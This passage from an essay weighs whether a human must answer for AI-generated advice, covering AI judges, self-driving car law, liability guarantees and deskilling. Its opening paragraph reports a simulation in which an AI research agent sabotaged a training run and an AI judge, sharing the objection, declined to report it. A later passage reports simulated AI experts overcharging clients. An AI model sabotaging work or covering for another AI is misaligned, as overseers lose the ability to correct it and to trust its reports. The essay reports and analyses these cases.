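Adding a second AI agent to check the first may not be enough. Bauer cites Goel and colleagues, who found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

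Bauer's model gives an idea of how much a shared blind spot could matter. Let θ₀ be the normal chance of proving a failure, ξ the extent to which the checker shares the adviser's AI model, and κ the share of errors that such models have in common. The actual chance of proving a failure is then

θ₀ × (1 − ξ × κ).

Suppose the retailer could normally prove 80% of failures, the adviser and the checker use the same model, and half of all errors are common to systems that share a model. The chance of proving a failure then falls to 40%. These inputs are invented, and Bauer does not claim to have estimated the real ones, but they show how a client could pay for a second opinion that is much less useful than an independent one.

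Independent information, such as the retailer's own customer records, would help more than another reviewer with the same data, and a program could examine it as well as a person could. So the principle supports separating advice from evaluation, but it does not show that the evaluator must be human. It is also a reason for human agencies not to grade their own campaigns.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

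The arguments so far have been about incentives. Another is that some people are owed a human decision even when the software's answer is correct. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives the examples of a defendant facing life in prison and a patient denied a life-saving treatment. Each deserves to have the decision made by someone who understands what it means for their life and takes responsibility for it.

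Susienka bases this on recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. A judge who reads out a program's sentence without endorsing it fails to give the defendant that respect. Delegating such decisions also harms the judge, who gradually loses the habit of thinking about what punishment is fair.

Many patients would probably accept a more accurate diagnosis from a machine if a doctor explained it kindly. This is consistent with Susienka's view if the doctor considers the diagnosis and adopts it as their own judgement. The view is harder to apply when the doctor disagrees with the machine, the machine is usually right, and the patient wants to live. In that case, respecting the patient seems to include telling them that the machine has a better record.

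The argument gives little support to advertising agencies. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions within relationships such as doctor and patient, and losing $40,000 doesn't insult a clothing company's dignity. An owner who has put their life savings into the company has a better claim to an adviser who takes the risk seriously, though ordinary professional care would cover most of what they are owed.

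People in other kinds of work often say that responsibility stays with them. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, report a discussion with 22 practitioners and academics, who broadly agreed that decisions about a system's design, and accountability for them, remain human. They would accept AI proposals they did not fully understand when little could go wrong. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports that workers in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria checked AI output before sharing it and saw themselves as finally responsible for it. These are small groups, and some of the participants would lose work if they were wrong. Their views are good evidence of what people currently expect, but weaker evidence that the expectation will last.

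### A company without a named person

The four-step argument ends with "a person or a firm", and a critic can reasonably ask why it needs the person. A firm usually has more money than any of its employees and can outlast them. Customers routinely buy from companies without knowing who designed the product, and they can claim a refund without finding out. Naming an individual may even let the firm treat its own failure as one employee's mistake.

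DeBardeleben accepts much of this but argues that a firm's liability has to affect what happens before the harm, through controls on what the software may do. Somebody has to set up those controls. The risk of losing $120,000 in fees improves the advice from the retailer's agency only if it influences an employee or owner who can change that advice.

An agency with a large bank balance, 200 AI agents and no staff could pay compensation. But if the retailer asked why the agency kept recommending the same target after the first bad month, the only answers would come from the software that had recommended it. The shareholders would care about the money, and one of them would have to decide whether the agency should change its advice, becoming the human who answers for it.

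So the client needs someone at the firm who can explain the decision and has the power to make a different one. It probably does not need a human to pay, or one to blame for every error.

### Guaranteed results and self-driving cars

British law on self-driving cars already moves responsibility from the user to a company. According to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can impose civil penalties on the company and order it to provide redress, and misrepresenting or withholding information that affects safety can be a crime.

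Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself, with exceptions such as failing to take over in time after a prompt from the car. The person also remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seatbelts. These provisions were not in force when Parliament passed the Act, but they assign responsibility in almost the opposite way to an advertising contract that makes the customer solely responsible for whatever the software does.

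Compensation has its own rules. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that under an earlier Act, in force since April 2021, insurers pay victims of accidents caused by self-driving vehicles directly, so an injured cyclist does not have to investigate the software before being paid. The insurers can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Parliament made the company responsible for the driving, but the company must still appoint a named manager who is responsible for giving regulators the information they require.

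A similar law for advertising could make the platform answer for the false cotton headline, but it would do less about the target return. A self-driving car company answers for its car running a red light on the way to Brighton, but not for the passenger arriving safely to find that the shop they wanted has closed. The retailer's $40,000 loss was more like the wasted trip, because the software pursued the target people had given it.

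A vendor could go further and guarantee that the advertising is worth its cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that software companies will compete on their ability to cover losses, which they call "liability-as-a-service". Suppose a vendor charges the retailer $5,000 a month and promises to make up any shortfall between the margin on incremental sales and the cost of the advertising. If there is a 10% chance of a $40,000 shortfall, the vendor expects to pay $4,000 and keeps $1,000 before its other costs. At 20%, it expects to pay $8,000, so it would have to raise its price, turn the retailer away or improve the campaign. The vendor would therefore have a strong reason to run the test that the agency skipped.

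This is a serious challenge to the argument. For a shop that sells ordinary goods and wants only profit this month, such a guarantee could be better than most human advice.

The vendor's guarantee would have to cover incremental sales, not just the reported return. The retailer could cause a shortfall itself by raising prices or running out of stock. Bauer's model assumes that clients cannot affect the chance of failure, but Bauer notes that when clients can, guarantees tend to cover only part of the loss. The vendor would also need enough money to pay, which is harder to ensure now that some insurers exclude claims involving AI.

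Liability for failure also does not stop an adviser from selling too much. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which AI clients could hire AI experts who were required to solve their problems. Every client hired one, but the experts always overcharged unless the researchers gave them a dislike of inequality. A vendor that offers a guarantee might likewise sell the retailer a $100,000 campaign when a $20,000 one would have worked nearly as well.

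Most importantly, somebody has to decide what is worth guaranteeing. The retailer might prefer to lose $10,000 this month to win customers who will stay for years. A vendor can price a guarantee once the retailer has made that choice, but the retailer may want advice on the choice from someone who does not sell guarantees.

### Software that explains itself better

An AI system could soon give better reasons than most agencies do, and in some cases probably does already. It can answer questions at any hour, compare ten possible targets and show its arithmetic. Human advisers forget why they made a choice, or think of respectable reasons for it afterwards. A program that disclosed the agency's unstated assumption about incremental sales without being asked would have served the retailer much better.

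This weakens the first step of the argument, because a client may no longer need a human to give reasons and answer questions. The client still needs an adviser who has something to lose, and may need one even more. If any adviser can produce a convincing explanation with little effort, the explanation is weaker evidence that the advice can be trusted.

A client could get reasons from the software and a guarantee from the company that sells it. That might be enough for routine campaigns with independently measurable results. The people who answered for the advice would then work at the vendor, deciding which guarantees it could afford to offer, and the client might never speak to them. A human adviser's position is much stronger when the client does not know what it wants, or when nobody will know for years whether the advice was good.

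### Paying someone to take the blame

Clients may also keep paying for human advisers because they want someone to dismiss when a campaign fails. An agency could meet that demand by giving a junior employee an impressive title and a small raise but no power to stop a launch, which would turn the job into the moral crumple zone described in the previous section.

This would not improve the advice because it fails the incentive condition. A threat works only on someone who can choose to be careful. If the account manager cannot refuse a bad target, making dismissal more painful only makes the manager unhappier. The agency might also become less careful, since someone else would absorb the consequences.

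Jacob Joseph of the marketing software company CleverTap told exchange4media that "accountability should follow control". He argues that agencies should answer for the goals and limits they set, but not for decisions they could neither see nor influence. That is fair for individual bids, but an agency that recommended an opaque system still has to answer for recommending it.

One sign of a real adviser is that they sometimes advise against a campaign and lose the fee. A signatory who has never refused anything may have seen only good proposals, but a client should ask for an example of a refusal. Some clients may knowingly want only someone to pay when things go wrong, which an insurer can provide more cheaply and without pretending that anyone checked the recommendation.

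### One person answering for far more work

Even if every client still wants a human to answer for the advice it gets, there may be much less work for advisers. Suppose an agency has 300 clients and each account manager handles 30, so it needs ten managers. If automation lets each manager handle 150, it needs two. Every client still has a named human, but eight of the ten jobs are gone unless the agency finds more clients or offers its clients more advice.

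Using an economic model, Catalini and colleagues predict something like this across the economy. In what they call a "sandwich", people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of people checks and underwrites the results. Cheaper advice might also save some of the jobs by bringing in small shops that could never afford an agency.

Managers with more clients answer for more spending and have less time to check it. A manager who works 160 hours a month has five hours and 20 minutes for each of 30 clients, but only 64 minutes for each of 150. Sixty-four minutes is less than the 100 minutes needed to read the sample of 200 adverts suggested earlier. If each client spends $100,000 a month, the manager with 150 clients answers for $15 million of advertising a month instead of $3 million. No account manager could repay more than a small fraction of that, so the firm or its insurer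 has to provide most of the financial backing.

One engineer can responsibly answer for a bridge that thousands of people cross every day, because the same calculations protect all of them. But retailers differ in their margins and customers, so an adviser cannot approve one target for 150 of them. Software could flag unusual accounts so that the adviser studies only those, but the original retailer's account would have looked normal.

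Future advisers also need a way to learn the job. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop", in which firms automate the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts. Experienced people can lose skills too. Bauer cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish medical centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the centres began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall, and finding growths is a different skill from judging an advertising target.

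An account manager may not need to know how to set bids by hand, but one who has only approved the software's targets may not think to ask how many of the buyers were already customers. An agency could have its juniors work out targets for a few clients before they see the software's figures. It would have to pay for hours that competitors could save, so it may do this only if clients ask who will be able to question the software in ten years.
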